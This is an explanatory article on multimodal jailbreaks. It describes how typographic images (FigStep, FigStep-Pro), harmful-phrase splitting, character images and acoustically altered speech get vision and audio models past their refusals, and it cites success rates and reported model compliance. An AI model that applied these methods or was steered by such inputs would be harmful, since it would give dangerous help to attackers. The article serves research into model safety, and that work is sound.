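# Image and audio jailbreaks, and whether a model's character holds across input types

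## How images and sound reach a language model, and what its character is

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many assistants built on these models now accept more than one kind of input, or modality. Vision-language models take text and images, audio-language models take text and sound, and omni-modal models take all three. Developers train these assistants to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it would normally refuse.

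The early jailbreaks of chat assistants used text. Attackers could later use images and recordings too, which raised the question of whether a model that learned its values mostly from text still acts on them when a request arrives as an image or a voice. The answer depends partly on how the model processes images and sound.

### One picture and one spoken sentence

The layers of a language model compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. To turn text into vectors, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up the vector it learned for each token in training. Qwen3-Omni, an openly released omni-modal model (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*), has a vocabulary of 151,643 ordinary tokens. No comparable list of all pictures exists, so a model needs another way to turn a picture into vectors.

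LLaVA, a vision-language model from 2023, uses about the simplest design, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) sets out. When a user sends a photograph of a kitchen with a typed question, the photograph X first enters an encoder g, a network already trained to turn images into numerical features. Its output, Z = g(X), is a grid of feature vectors for the different parts of the picture. These vectors are the wrong length for the language model, so a trainable matrix W, called the projector, computes H = WZ, where every vector in H is as long as a word vector. The model then joins H and the question's word vectors into one sequence and runs its usual layers over it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) calls the projected vectors a short sequence of "visual words". The phrase fits their place in the input but is a little misleading, because a word vector comes from a fixed set, whereas a visual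 vector can land anywhere in the space, including places that no word occupies.

Speech reaches the model in a similar way, but with more steps. If a user speaks for three seconds, Qwen3-Omni samples the recording 16,000 times a second, which gives 48,000 numbers. It converts these into a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands. A new column starts every 10 milliseconds, so three seconds make about 300 columns. The audio encoder condenses these eightfold into 37 or 38 vectors, each covering about 80 milliseconds of speech. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, the encoder was trained on 20 million hours of audio, nine-tenths of it speech recognition data. That training should make it good at recognizing words, but it is less certain how much of a pleading or threatening tone it keeps.

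From this point on, text, images and audio all pass through the same network, and no second language model with its own rules handles the encoder's output. The layers still have some means of telling the input types apart, because position codes mark image vectors by row and column and audio vectors by time.

### Joining the parts late or early

LLaVA uses a projector to adapt an already trained encoder to an already trained language model. Researchers call this late fusion, or an adapter-based design. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a thin projector feeds a frozen language model and no training signal reaches the encoder. This keeps training simple but limits how well the parts can work together. It also matters for safety, because the frozen language model learned what to refuse before it received any images.

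The alternative is to mix the modalities from the beginning. In native multimodal pre-training, as *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines it, a single model learns from scratch on sequences that alternate image patches and text, though the training objective scores only its text predictions. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that the field is shifting toward this approach and names Gemini and Llama 4 among its examples. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) notes that many models still add vision to a language model pretrained on text alone. The two approaches can overlap. Qwen3-Omni has separately trained encoders, like LLaVA, but its developers mixed in other modalities during the early stage of text pretraining. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) presents its successor, which continues the native approach.

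In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) indirectly measured whether the point at which images enter a model changes what carries over from text. They trained small models, from 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters, and varied that point. With a fixed amount of data, early mixing protected performance on text, while late fusion gave better predictions on image captions, though this advantage shrank as the models grew. They also estimated that one token of plain text taught a model as much as 1.34 tokens of interleaved text and pictures when it was predicting such documents, but only as much as 0.013 caption tokens when it was predicting image captions. The study didn't test refusals, and prediction scores don't directly measure a model's values. Still, the results make it hard to assume that what a model learns from text will carry over equally to every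 input that includes a picture.

A speech system can feed sound directly into the language model, as Qwen3-Omni does, or it can use a cascade, which transcribes the recording and gives the transcript to an ordinary language model. The question of whether the model's values hold for speech hardly arises with a cascade, because the model receives only text. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, found that the direct approach can be largely equivalent to a cascade.

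Billa compared speech models with cascades built on the same underlying language model, so that any difference had to come from the handling of sound. One speech model, Ultravox, scored 0.93 for agreement with its cascade when sorting spoken news items by topic, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Another, Qwen2-Audio, agreed with its cascade less often, scoring as low as 0.54 on judging sentiment.

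Billa then looked inside these two models and found pieces of the transcript in the late layers of both, although neither had been given one. Deleting the directions in the activations that predicted the utterance's first word reduced accuracy to almost zero on every task. Deleting a random set of directions of the same size lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics only from 82.9% to 78.9%. A milder deletion, aimed at sequences of letters, left Ultravox with 63.8% accuracy on sentiment, so the size of the drop depends on what is removed. Pitch and loudness could also be read from the late layers, but removing them lowered Ultravox's accuracy on emotion and sarcasm by only three or four points. Qwen2-Audio lost 18 points on emotion, but a random deletion lowered its accuracy more, so that loss is little evidence that it relies on pitch and loudness.

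At least two speech models convert much of their audio input into something like text. Refusal behavior learned from text might therefore carry over to speech, since the input would be in a familiar form. Billa's tasks were harmless classification exercises, so testing this would require harmful requests.

### Safety training and its reliance on text

A language model first goes through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents. The pre-trained model will continue harmful text, such as a recipe for poison, as readily as harmless text. Post-training then uses dialogues between a user and an assistant to turn the model into that assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes the kinds of answers people prefer more likely and other kinds less likely. Both methods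 teach the model to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal is the good or preferred answer to them.

The dialogues have mostly been written ones, in good part because of the order in which these systems are built. LLaVA's developers started from Vicuna, a language model they picked for its skill in following written instructions. They then trained the combined system to talk about pictures, using instructions and answers about images, many of which GPT-4 had generated. A developer who works this way inherits whatever refusals the language model already has, and has some reason to hope they will hold for pictures too, because text and images pass through the same layers.

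Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) described the weak point of this plan in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*. Safety work had concentrated on the language model, while each added encoder gave unsafe content a new way in. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a later survey, raises a similar concern, citing high success rates for harmful questions in audio form as a sign that safety in text does not ensure safety in audio.

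### The Assistant as a character

An assistant's character is the stable set of values and dispositions that training gives it. It shows in the assistant's refusal of harmful requests, its moral judgement and its recognisable manner. There is a fairly definite theory behind the term.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, because predicting how a story or a forum argument continues requires representing the beliefs and aims of the people in it. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Users interact mainly with the Assistant, and its traits largely determine what the system does. All three researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They say the idea is not new.

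The theory predicts that training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give that answer. This fits the finding that models trained narrowly on insecure code came to express a wish to harm people, as if the training had made them more like a malicious programmer. The broader change did not appear when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, so that supplying it was no sign of malice. Evidence from inside a model is also consistent with the theory. In a version of GPT-4o that had acquired this kind of malice, one internal feature had an especially strong influence on the bad behaviour, and the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents.

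Other observations fit this view less well. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when they gave it the beginning of a document on producing a biological weapon, with no user or Assistant in the text. Its reluctance had evidently spread beyond the dialogue format used in post-training, which gives some hope that it also spreads to images. But if the Assistant were only a simulated character, it should have had no influence on a document in which it did not appear. Researchers have also found a few internal features that exist only after post-training, some of which relate to refusal. Refusal may therefore be partly a trait of the character and partly something that post-training added separately.

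The hardest cases for the theory to explain are strings of near-gibberish, found by computer search, that make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues doubt that the model takes such a string as a reason for the Assistant to help. They suggest that the string exploits a bug in the language model and makes it portray the character badly, much as a drunken author might. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test with such attacks, because any successful attack that has no sensible interpretation can be attributed to a bug. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete the theory is.

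Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tried to locate a model's character in its activations, the vectors that its layers compute. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answered 240 questions under each of five instructions per role. Another language model checked whether each response expressed the role, and the researchers averaged the activations for those that did to get a vector for the role. In every model, these vectors differed most along a direction with figures such as bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end. The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the role vectors.

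The axis turned out to affect behaviour. Lu and colleagues took 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a written instruction to adopt a persona likely to answer it. The three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of them, against 0.5% to 4.5% when the question came alone. Pushing the activations towards the Assistant end reduced the harmful answers considerably. Usually the model still took up the question and steered it towards something harmless. A gentler method, activation capping, changes the activation vector h only when it has drifted too far:

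h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies along it, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If ⟨h, v⟩ falls below τ, the formula adjusts h to raise it to τ. Otherwise h stays the same. In Qwen and Llama, this removed nearly 60% of the harmful answers without lowering scores on four tests of general ability.

About 40% of the harmful answers remain, so distance from the Assistant is only part of what makes an answer harmful. The angel and demon roles also show this, since they are about equally far from the Assistant but the demon is more harmful. Still, the experiment supports the modest claim, directly relevant to jailbreaks, that post-training moves a model to a certain region among possible characters and, in the paper's words, "only loosely tethers" it there.

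All of this evidence comes from written roles, questions and jailbreaks, and none of the three models was a frontier system. Marks and colleagues come closest to the subject when they suggest in an aside that training on "exotic modalities that humans lack", such as genomic data or readings from industrial sensors, might make assistants less like characters. Pictures and speech are hardly exotic in that sense, since people in stories see and hear things. The Assistant would plausibly respond to a photograph as it responds to a description of one, but that is an extrapolation.

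### How to sort the attacks and score them

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines jailbreaks as the bypassing of safety mechanisms to obtain content that a model would normally block. Liu and colleagues frame the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker seeks an input x that maximises the harmfulness of the model's answer while keeping the visible toxicity of x below some threshold. Images can help the attacker stay below that threshold because the typed part of a request can look innocent if the image holds the rest.

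What holds the rest gives a useful way to sort the attacks.

| What carries the harmful request | In an image | In sound |
|---|---|---|
| Legible words | The request as written text (a typographic prompt) | The request read aloud |
| Depicted or spoken meaning | A picture that supplies the object, context or role missing from the typed text (a framed image) | A scene, a role or a manner of speaking that puts the request in a different light |
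| A perturbation without meaning | Changes to pixel values, found by numerical optimisation | Changes to sound samples, found in the same way |

Audio attacks are harder to sort this way, because a spoken request always has both words and a manner of speaking. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) instead uses four classes: semantic attacks, which rely on what someone says; acoustic attacks, which rely on how it sounds; signal attacks, which work on the audio signal; and embedding attacks, which work on the vectors derived from it. Attackers can also combine attacks from different rows of the table, for example by optimising an image and its accompanying text together.

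Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers. Anyone who can upload a picture to a commercial assistant can try an image containing written words or a suggestive scene. The search for a perturbation usually starts from gradients, and so from a model whose weights are public.

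Studies usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which it obtains a harmful answer. In the persona experiment, the success rates were 65.3% to 88.5% with the jailbreak and low without it, which shows that the jailbreak caused the increase. A language model judged the answers, and Lu and colleagues found that its verdicts agreed with a person's on 91.6% of 200 samples. Success rates of 20% in one study and 30% in another may differ only because the studies used different judges or different questions.

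### Three hypotheses

There are three broad ways in which character might relate to modality, and they predict different things.

The meaning hypothesis holds that a model's character acts on what a request means, once the model has worked that out, so it applies to any input the model can understand. A model that refuses a typed request should refuse it just as often when the same words appear in an image or are spoken aloud, provided it can read or hear them. A misleading scene or role could still jailbreak the model, as it does in text. The persona selection model suggests the same, since it explains an answer by the sort of character who would give it, regardless of how the question arrived. Billa's finding that speech models form something like a transcript makes the hypothesis plausible for speech.

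Under the form hypothesis, a model's character is tied to the text inputs used in its safety training. A harmful request in an image or in speech would then reach the parts of the model that understand and answer it, but would not trigger a refusal. If so, plain, legible words in an image should often succeed without any disguise, and the model should describe the request correctly while complying with it.

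The weak-signal hypothesis lies between them. It proposes that the model's character extends to images and sound, but that the internal signal that a request is harmful is weaker than it is for text. If so, refusals should become rarer without disappearing, the model should stop refusing borderline requests before blatant ones, and strengthening the signal inside the model should restore refusals. Researchers can check this directly if refusal corresponds to a direction in the activations.

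A fair test gives the same model the same request in several forms and checks each time that the model understood it. Without that check, a model that cannot read the words in a picture could appear to have good character simply because it does not give a harmful answer to them. The result could also differ between an adapter-based model and one trained on pictures from the start. Perturbations need separate treatment because they have no meaning for a character to respond to. Their success fits all three hypotheses, but it can show how easily an attacker can disrupt the mechanisms any character depends on.

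## Harmful requests written inside images: FigStep and its successors

A harmful request written legibly in an image is close to a direct test of the form hypothesis, because the words mean the same as if a user had typed them and only their route into the model changes. The attack requires a model that can read text in images. Vision encoders could do this before the first such jailbreaks, and the ability turned out to be a weakness in itself.

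### Written labels and CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, and found individual neurons that respond to a subject in whatever form it appears. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider". Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. When the team found that CLIP used writing to classify pictures, he suggested trying to mislead it with writing.

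CLIP classifies a picture by scoring how well each of several captions fits it. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* includes a photograph of a meerkat with the word "iPod" pasted over it. CLIP gave "iPod" 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The researchers called this a typographic attack.

*Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) showed that written labels can mislead GPT-4V, Google Bard, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 as well as CLIP. OpenAI, which built CLIP, had thought the weakness was specific to CLIP and blamed its joint training on text and images, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. The 2024 paper also found that CLIP almost always avoided the mistake when the captions it could choose from mentioned the writing, such as one describing a picture of a cat with the word "dog" on it. The encoder had evidently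 registered both the animal and the word, but the narrower choice of captions had hidden this. More informative prompts also cut the vision-language models' average loss of performance from 42.07% to 13.90%.

An assistant that uses such an encoder can therefore receive the meaning of words in a picture, which lets an attacker deliver a request inside an image.

### FigStep

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) splits a harmful request between an image and a text prompt. The image shows the harmful topic in plain type as the heading of an empty list, and the text prompt is a harmless instruction to complete the list.

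The researchers tested FigStep with 500 questions, 50 for each of ten forbidden topics, which GPT-4 wrote and they checked by hand. They used six open models: two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, three versions of MiniGPT-4, and CogVLM. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 44.8% of the questions when they were typed and 82.5% when they were presented with FigStep. People judged the answers. The researchers tried each question five times and counted a success if any attempt worked, so the rates for a single attempt would be lower. On a sample of 50 questions, one attempt succeeded 82% of the time with the larger LLaVA and up to 60% of the time with CogVLM and the MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2.

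The averages combine very different results. The MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2, a language model with fairly strict safety training, answered 23.8% of the harmful questions when they were typed and 82.6% with FigStep. Most of its answers to typed questions were on three topics that involve expert advice, where it answered 67.33%. On the other seven topics, it answered only 5.14% of typed questions, and FigStep raised this to 76.86%. The MiniGPT-4 built on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna already answered 83.4% of typed questions, so FigStep had little room to raise the rate.

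CogVLM showed the largest rise, from 8.2% to 87.0%, but this is misleading because its low rate on typed questions was mostly due to confusion. Gong and colleagues noticed that it often failed to understand a typed question that came without an image, and would reply that the image didn't mention any such method.

Their explanation is that training matched the image vectors to the text vectors in meaning but not in safety. As evidence, they plotted the last-layer vectors for harmless and forbidden questions in two dimensions. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the two kinds of question formed separate groups when typed but overlapped when presented through FigStep. The groups also stayed separate when the researchers typed out all of FigStep's words, so the wording alone does not explain the overlap. CogVLM did not separate the groups in any format. A two-dimensional plot is weak evidence about a space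 with thousands of dimensions, and later studies have measured the activations more directly.

Commercial systems resisted FigStep better. OpenAI had added a tool to GPT-4V that looks for harmful text in images. FigStep succeeded on 34% of questions with GPT-4V and 48% with GPT-4o, compared with 18% and 28% for typed questions. The researchers then built FigStep-Pro, which splits the harmful phrase across several images so that no single image contains anything a filter would flag, and the model has to put the phrase together. This raised the success rates to 70% for GPT-4V and 62% for GPT-4o, which suggests that a text filter offers limited protection when the model can recognize phrases that the filter misses.

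### The same principle on models from 2025

Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025), all at the company Enkrypt AI, tested these methods on newer models and added audio in *Beyond Text*, a NeurIPS workshop paper. Their 1,900 prompts (190 in text, 570 with images and 1,140 in audio) cover three categories: general harms such as hate speech and criminal planning; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers; and the sexual exploitation of children, using only text and no abuse images. GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

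The researchers tested image attacks on four models: Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o. Besides FigStep and FigStep-Pro, they used a masking method that leaves a phrase out of the typed request and puts it in the image. Typed requests hardly ever succeeded. On CBRN requests, FigStep reached a 75% success rate against the Llama 4 models, and FigStep-Pro reached up to 89%.

The same two models complied much less often with requests involving general harms, where FigStep's success rate reached 9.1% and FigStep-Pro's reached at most 40.8%. On child exploitation requests, the more elaborate methods succeeded 3% to 9% of the time. Even on CBRN requests, success rates against GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o peaked at 17% to 24%, so the highest rates in the results came from one family of models on CBRN requests.

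Kumar and colleagues also sorted Scout's 760 answers by type. The judge counted 305 of them as harmful, and 155 of those gave instructions with a warning. Scout presumably recognized the subject as dangerous when it added a warning. Most of the unsuccessful attempts drew some kind of refusal, and only one drew an off-topic answer. Scout seems to have interpreted most of the prompts correctly, whether it refused or answered.

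For the audio tests, a synthetic voice read the requests to GPT-4o Audio, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then altered the recordings by adding an echo, changing the pitch, speed or volume, or combining several changes, but a person could still understand the words.

| Request | Unaltered speech | Altered speech |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 25.0% for GPT-4o Audio, 19.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro | With an echo, 74.0% for GPT-4o Audio and 75.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash |
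| Child exploitation | Near zero | For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 63.3% with a change of speed and 56.7% with a change of volume; below 25% for the other two models |
| General harms | Near zero | Below 10% for most alterations |

Changes in pitch and volume worked about as well as an echo on CBRN requests. An echo adds no role or story and hides no part of the request, so it seems unlikely to disguise the speaker's intent. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models' safety mechanisms respond to acoustic patterns rather than meaning. The GPT-4o Audio result is good evidence for something like this, because the same model was tested on the same kind of request with and without the echo.

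Other parts of the study are weaker. The researchers left out types of prompt that had little effect on their target models, so the success rates are for selected attacks rather than typical ones. The samples are also small, and the 63.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 19 of 30 requests. The much-quoted contrast between 0% for GPT-4o in text and 74% in audio seems to compare two versions of the model, since the audio conditions include no typed baseline. Kumar and colleagues also describe Llama 4 as robust to audio and Gemini as fairly resistant to images, but they list neither among the models for those tests.

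### What failed

There are two obvious explanations for why these attacks work. Words in an image may not trigger refusal, as the form hypothesis predicts. Or splitting the request between text and image may hide its purpose, because the typed part looks harmless and the part in the image is only a phrase.

An inability to read the text is unlikely to be the explanation for current models. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, asked six recent GPT, Gemini and Claude models to transcribe short phrases in sharp outline, each laid over a second, blurry phrase. The models transcribed the sharp phrase exactly 80.3% to 99.7% of the time, but almost never recovered the blurry one at full resolution.

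Gong and colleagues had already run controls that help separate the explanations. They gave three models 50 questions, varying both where the harmful words appeared and whether the request was a direct question or a list to complete.

| Harmful words | Form of the request | LLaVA-1.5 13B | MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | Direct question | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Typed | List to complete | 60% | 30% | 0% |
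| In the image | Direct question | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| In the image | List to complete (FigStep) | 92% | 90% | 82% |

The high rates required both putting the request in an image and phrasing it as a list to fill in. A direct question in an image did not work well, which suggests that models can refuse requests written in images. The list format alone was not enough either, since the typed version reached only 30% with MiniGPT-4. Gong and colleagues suggest that a direct question triggers refusal more easily than a fill-in task, even when the question is in the image. The table fits that explanation, but it counts only harmful answers and does not separate refusals from failures to understand the task.

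In *Text2VLM*, Downer, Craven and colleagues (2025) present a tool that rewrites existing sets of text prompts by moving the words that make a request harmful into a numbered list in an image and leaving numbered gaps in the typed text. They tested four open models, two LLaVA-1.6 and two VILA-1.5, on prompts about cyberattacks, hate speech and dangerous medical advice. All four refused the rewritten prompts less often. The drop was largest for medical prompts, which the models had mostly refused in typed form. For some of the other prompts, refusals had little room to fall because the models seldom refused the typed versions.

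Understanding also fell on harmless control questions, where the models understood nearly every typed version but noticeably fewer of the versions with an image. The more important comparison is among prompts that a model had understood, and Downer and colleagues report that refusals declined there too. Their measure is rough because it detects refusals by searching for set phrases such as "I'm unable", which a model might also use when it can't read the picture. That error would make the decline in refusals look smaller than it was. A bigger problem is that the tool shortens long prompts before dividing them, so in those cases the wording changed as well as the medium. The study also has no fully typed version with the same gaps and list, so its results can't separate the effect of using an image from the effect of dividing the prompt.

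The results differ when the whole request goes into the image. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, a Cisco study, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) tested 1,000 prompts that already contained text jailbreaks. They presented each one both as typed text and as an image accompanied by a neutral typed instruction, and they switched off the external filters on the commercial models.

| Model | Typed prompt | Image, at the most effective size of writing |
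|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 48.9% | 48.2% |

No model was easier to jailbreak through images than through text, and two were much harder. Part of the difference comes from near-gibberish jailbreak strings, which depend on exact tokens and may become less effective when shown as an image. Their success rate on GPT-4o fell from 76.4% to 4.9%. But jailbreaks in ordinary language also lost about half or more of their success on GPT-4o and Claude. The absolute rates are probably too high, because the judge counted any useful information as a success, even with disclaimers.

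The simple version of the form hypothesis looks wrong, at least for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Writing a request as plain words in an image did not get it past these models' refusals, and may even have made them more careful. *Reading Between the Pixels* and *FigStep* used very different models and prompts, but in both, moving an undivided request into the image helped the attacker little or not at all.

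*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) compared ten models under several combinations of typed query and image, and found that refusal depended mainly on the typed query. Models refused harmful text in an image between 10% and 60% of the time in one condition, but between 61% and 100% of the time when the typed part was a neutral template. The researchers propose that a model that reads the words reactivates the safety behavior it learned for text. Harmful text in an image would then trigger refusal, but unreliably, which is closer to the weak-signal hypothesis.

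Asking the model to transcribe the image before answering would test this more directly. If a model complies with a request in an image but refuses after transcribing it, its refusal depended on having the words as text. If it transcribes the full request and still complies, the medium was probably not the problem. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (2026) includes a similar condition, in which the model transcribes the text, judges whether it is harmful and only then answers or refuses.

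When a request is split between an image and typed text, the image's transcript has to be read together with the typed part, because the phrase in the image may look innocent alone. When Gong and colleagues gave Llama 2 the text extracted from FigStep's images, it classified only 40% of it as harmful. An instruction to judge safety also reminds the model to be careful, so a fair test needs a condition with the reminder and no transcription. When Gong and colleagues tried such a reminder against FigStep, the attack's success rate fell from 90% to 80% for MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 64% for CogVLM, but stayed at 92% for LLaVA.

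### How closely the image matches the text

Balakrishnan and colleagues also looked at why some images of a prompt work better than others. They used embedding models, which map text and images into one space of vectors. For a prompt p and its image I, they measured the distance

d = ‖ e(I)/‖e(I)‖ − e(p)/‖e(p)‖ ‖

where e(I) and e(p) are the two vectors. Dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction, so d² = 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The distance is 0 when the directions are identical and about 1.41 when they are at right angles. In one embedding model, the average distance fell from 1.265 for the smallest writing to 1.090 for the largest, which corresponds to a rise in the cosine from about 0.20 to 0.41.

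Attacks succeeded more often when the distance was smaller. Across twelve font sizes, the correlation between distance and success rate was between −0.71 and −0.93 for all eight pairings of four target models with two embedding models. The relationship mostly held when the researchers blurred, rotated or otherwise degraded the images.

The most likely reason is legibility. Success rose sharply once the writing was big enough to read and then levelled off, while the distance mostly kept falling. Each correlation is also based on only twelve averages. The distance might help predict whether a model can read the writing, but it is a poor guide to whether the model will refuse. The group of prompts with the closest match to their images never succeeded on GPT-4o in image form, while a group with a looser match succeeded 38.4% of the time.

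*Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* argues that degraded images can get around safety training. This seems to contradict the Cisco results, where heavy blur reduced attack success on all four models. Both could be true if, at some intermediate level of degradation, a model can read the words but is less likely to detect the harm. The Cisco data show no sign of this, since moderate blur also lowered attack success slightly.

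### Instructions planted by someone else

In all these tests the harmful request comes from the user. Text in an image can also come from a third party, for instance on a web page that an assistant visits during a task, or on a sign in front of a robot's camera. This is prompt injection. As Gong and colleagues point out, the planted text conflicts with the user's instruction, whereas in FigStep the two work together. A planted instruction may only ask for a different task, one the model would normally agree to do, so the assistant has to recognize whose instructions to follow as well as refuse harmful ones. Balakrishnan and colleagues present their study as one of prompt injection and have browser and computer-use agents in mind. But their typed instruction told the model to follow the text in the image, so their results mainly concern harmful requests from users. They don't show how often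 an agent would obey a third party's text against its user's wishes.

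## Pictures that supply the meaning or the role

A user might upload a photograph of a birdhouse and type, "How do I make this object?" Only the photograph shows what the user wants to make. If the user swaps it for a photograph of a dangerous object, the request becomes harmful even though the typed words stay the same. An image can also supply the context that makes a harmless-sounding question unsafe, as when a user asks whether a spot is good for a picnic and attaches a photograph of a railway track.

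FigStep also splits requests, but it puts the missing part in words that the model only has to read. When a photograph supplies the missing part, the model has to recognise what the photograph shows, combine that with the typed question and judge the two together.

### MM-SafetyBench

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built *MM-SafetyBench*, an early test of framed images that researchers still use. They had GPT-4 write questions in 13 categories, such as fraud, hate speech and health advice, then dropped repeats and any question that GPT-4 answered precisely. They replaced the key phrase in each of the 1,680 remaining questions with a reference to an image. They then made three images for each question: a picture generated from the phrase, the phrase in plain type, and the two combined. This gave 5,040 pairs of text and image.

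The three versions help separate the effect of a picture from the effect of written words. The table gives attack success rates for two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. The models already answered most typed questions in five categories, which cover politics and legal, financial and health advice. The table therefore also gives averages for the other eight categories, calculated from the published results.

| Where the key phrase appears | 7B, all 13 categories | 7B, eight harmful categories | 13B, all 13 categories | 13B, eight harmful categories |
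|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the typed question | 41.0% | 11.4% | 44.6% | 15.6% |
| In a generated picture | 45.4% | 16.1% | 45.2% | 16.1% |
| In writing in the image | 71.5% | 55.2% | 72.2% | 56.1% |
| In a picture with writing below it | 72.1% | 55.6% | 72.9% | 57.0% |

The generated picture alone added about five points for the smaller model and hardly anything for the larger one. The written phrase added at least 40 points in the eight harmful categories. The pictures' effect varied a lot by subject. They raised the smaller model's rate on illegal activity from 5.25% to 22.68% but lowered the larger model's rate on malware from 32.14% to 11.36%.

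The rates for pictures alone were probably low partly because many of the pictures didn't convey the phrase. An image generator can draw a weapon, but it can hardly draw a particular kind of malware so that a viewer could name it. So the low rates are weak evidence of good judgement. The high rates for the combined images are mostly due to the writing in them.

A smaller pilot gives better evidence that pictures themselves matter. Liu, Zhu and colleagues gave 300 harmful questions in full to LLaVA-1.5, each with either a photograph of its subject or an unrelated one. With unrelated photographs, the attack success rate was about 5.1% for illegal activities and 2.3% for hate speech. The rates were much higher with photographs of the subject, even though these added no information to the question. The researchers suggest that a relevant picture engages the part of the system that links images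 to text, which usually learns from data without safety examples, whereas with an unrelated picture the language model still controls the response. This is a hypothesis, because the pilot measured only the model's answers and not what happened inside it.

### A character in the picture

A picture can also give the model a character to play. In *Visual-RolePlay*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2024) had a language model invent characters with harmful traits and an image generator draw them. The typed text contained nothing harmful and asked the target model to respond as the character in the image.

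They tested this on LLaVA-1.6, Qwen-VL-Chat, OmniLMM, InternVL-Chat-V1.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, using two collections of harmful questions, RedTeam-2K and HarmBench. An answer counted as a success only if it was harmful and relevant to the question. On average, the success rate was 14.3 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier attacks, FigStep and the method from MM-SafetyBench. The researchers also made a universal version, which uses some of the questions to select one character for all the rest, and they report that it generalized well.

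The margin doesn't show how much the drawn figure contributed, because the image also contained a written description of the character and the harmful request. The natural comparison is with the same role in typed text, since Lu and colleagues found that typed personas can be very effective on their own. If a typed villain works as well as a drawn one, the attack exposes a weakness in the model's character rather than in its handling of pictures, a possibility the meaning hypothesis allows for.

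### The same requests with and without an image

In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a nearly matched comparison by giving six models each of 972 questions from eight harmful categories of MM-SafetyBench, once as typed text and once divided between text and an image. For the open models, GPT-5.4-mini then checked whether the answers that weren't refusals addressed the original typed question.

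| Model | Refused when typed | Refused with an image | Unrefused answers that fully addressed the request | Unrefused answers that partly addressed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 41.56% | 0.62% | 71.19% | 11.86% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 30.35% | 4.01% | 25.00% | 68.75% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 82.00% | 49.79% | 69.77% | 27.91% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 76.23% | 49.28% | 79.76% | 15.48% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02% | 57.00% | not reported | not reported |
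| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.03% | 46.91% | not reported | not reported |

Every model refused less often when part of the request was in an image. Refusal rates fell by an average of 31.61 percentage points for the four open models, and by 26.02 and 22.12 points for the two closed models. Little of this drop came from models misunderstanding the request. When the open models didn't refuse, an average of 92.43% of their answers addressed the harmful request at least partly, which generally required getting the missing phrase from the image.

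Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash to check whether the two forms of each harmful request had the same intent. The models classified 97% and 98% of the pairs as matching, respectively. This check is weaker than those figures suggest, because the models received only the typed part of the divided request. They couldn't confirm that the image supplied the right phrase, so their classifications must often have relied on the assumption that it did.

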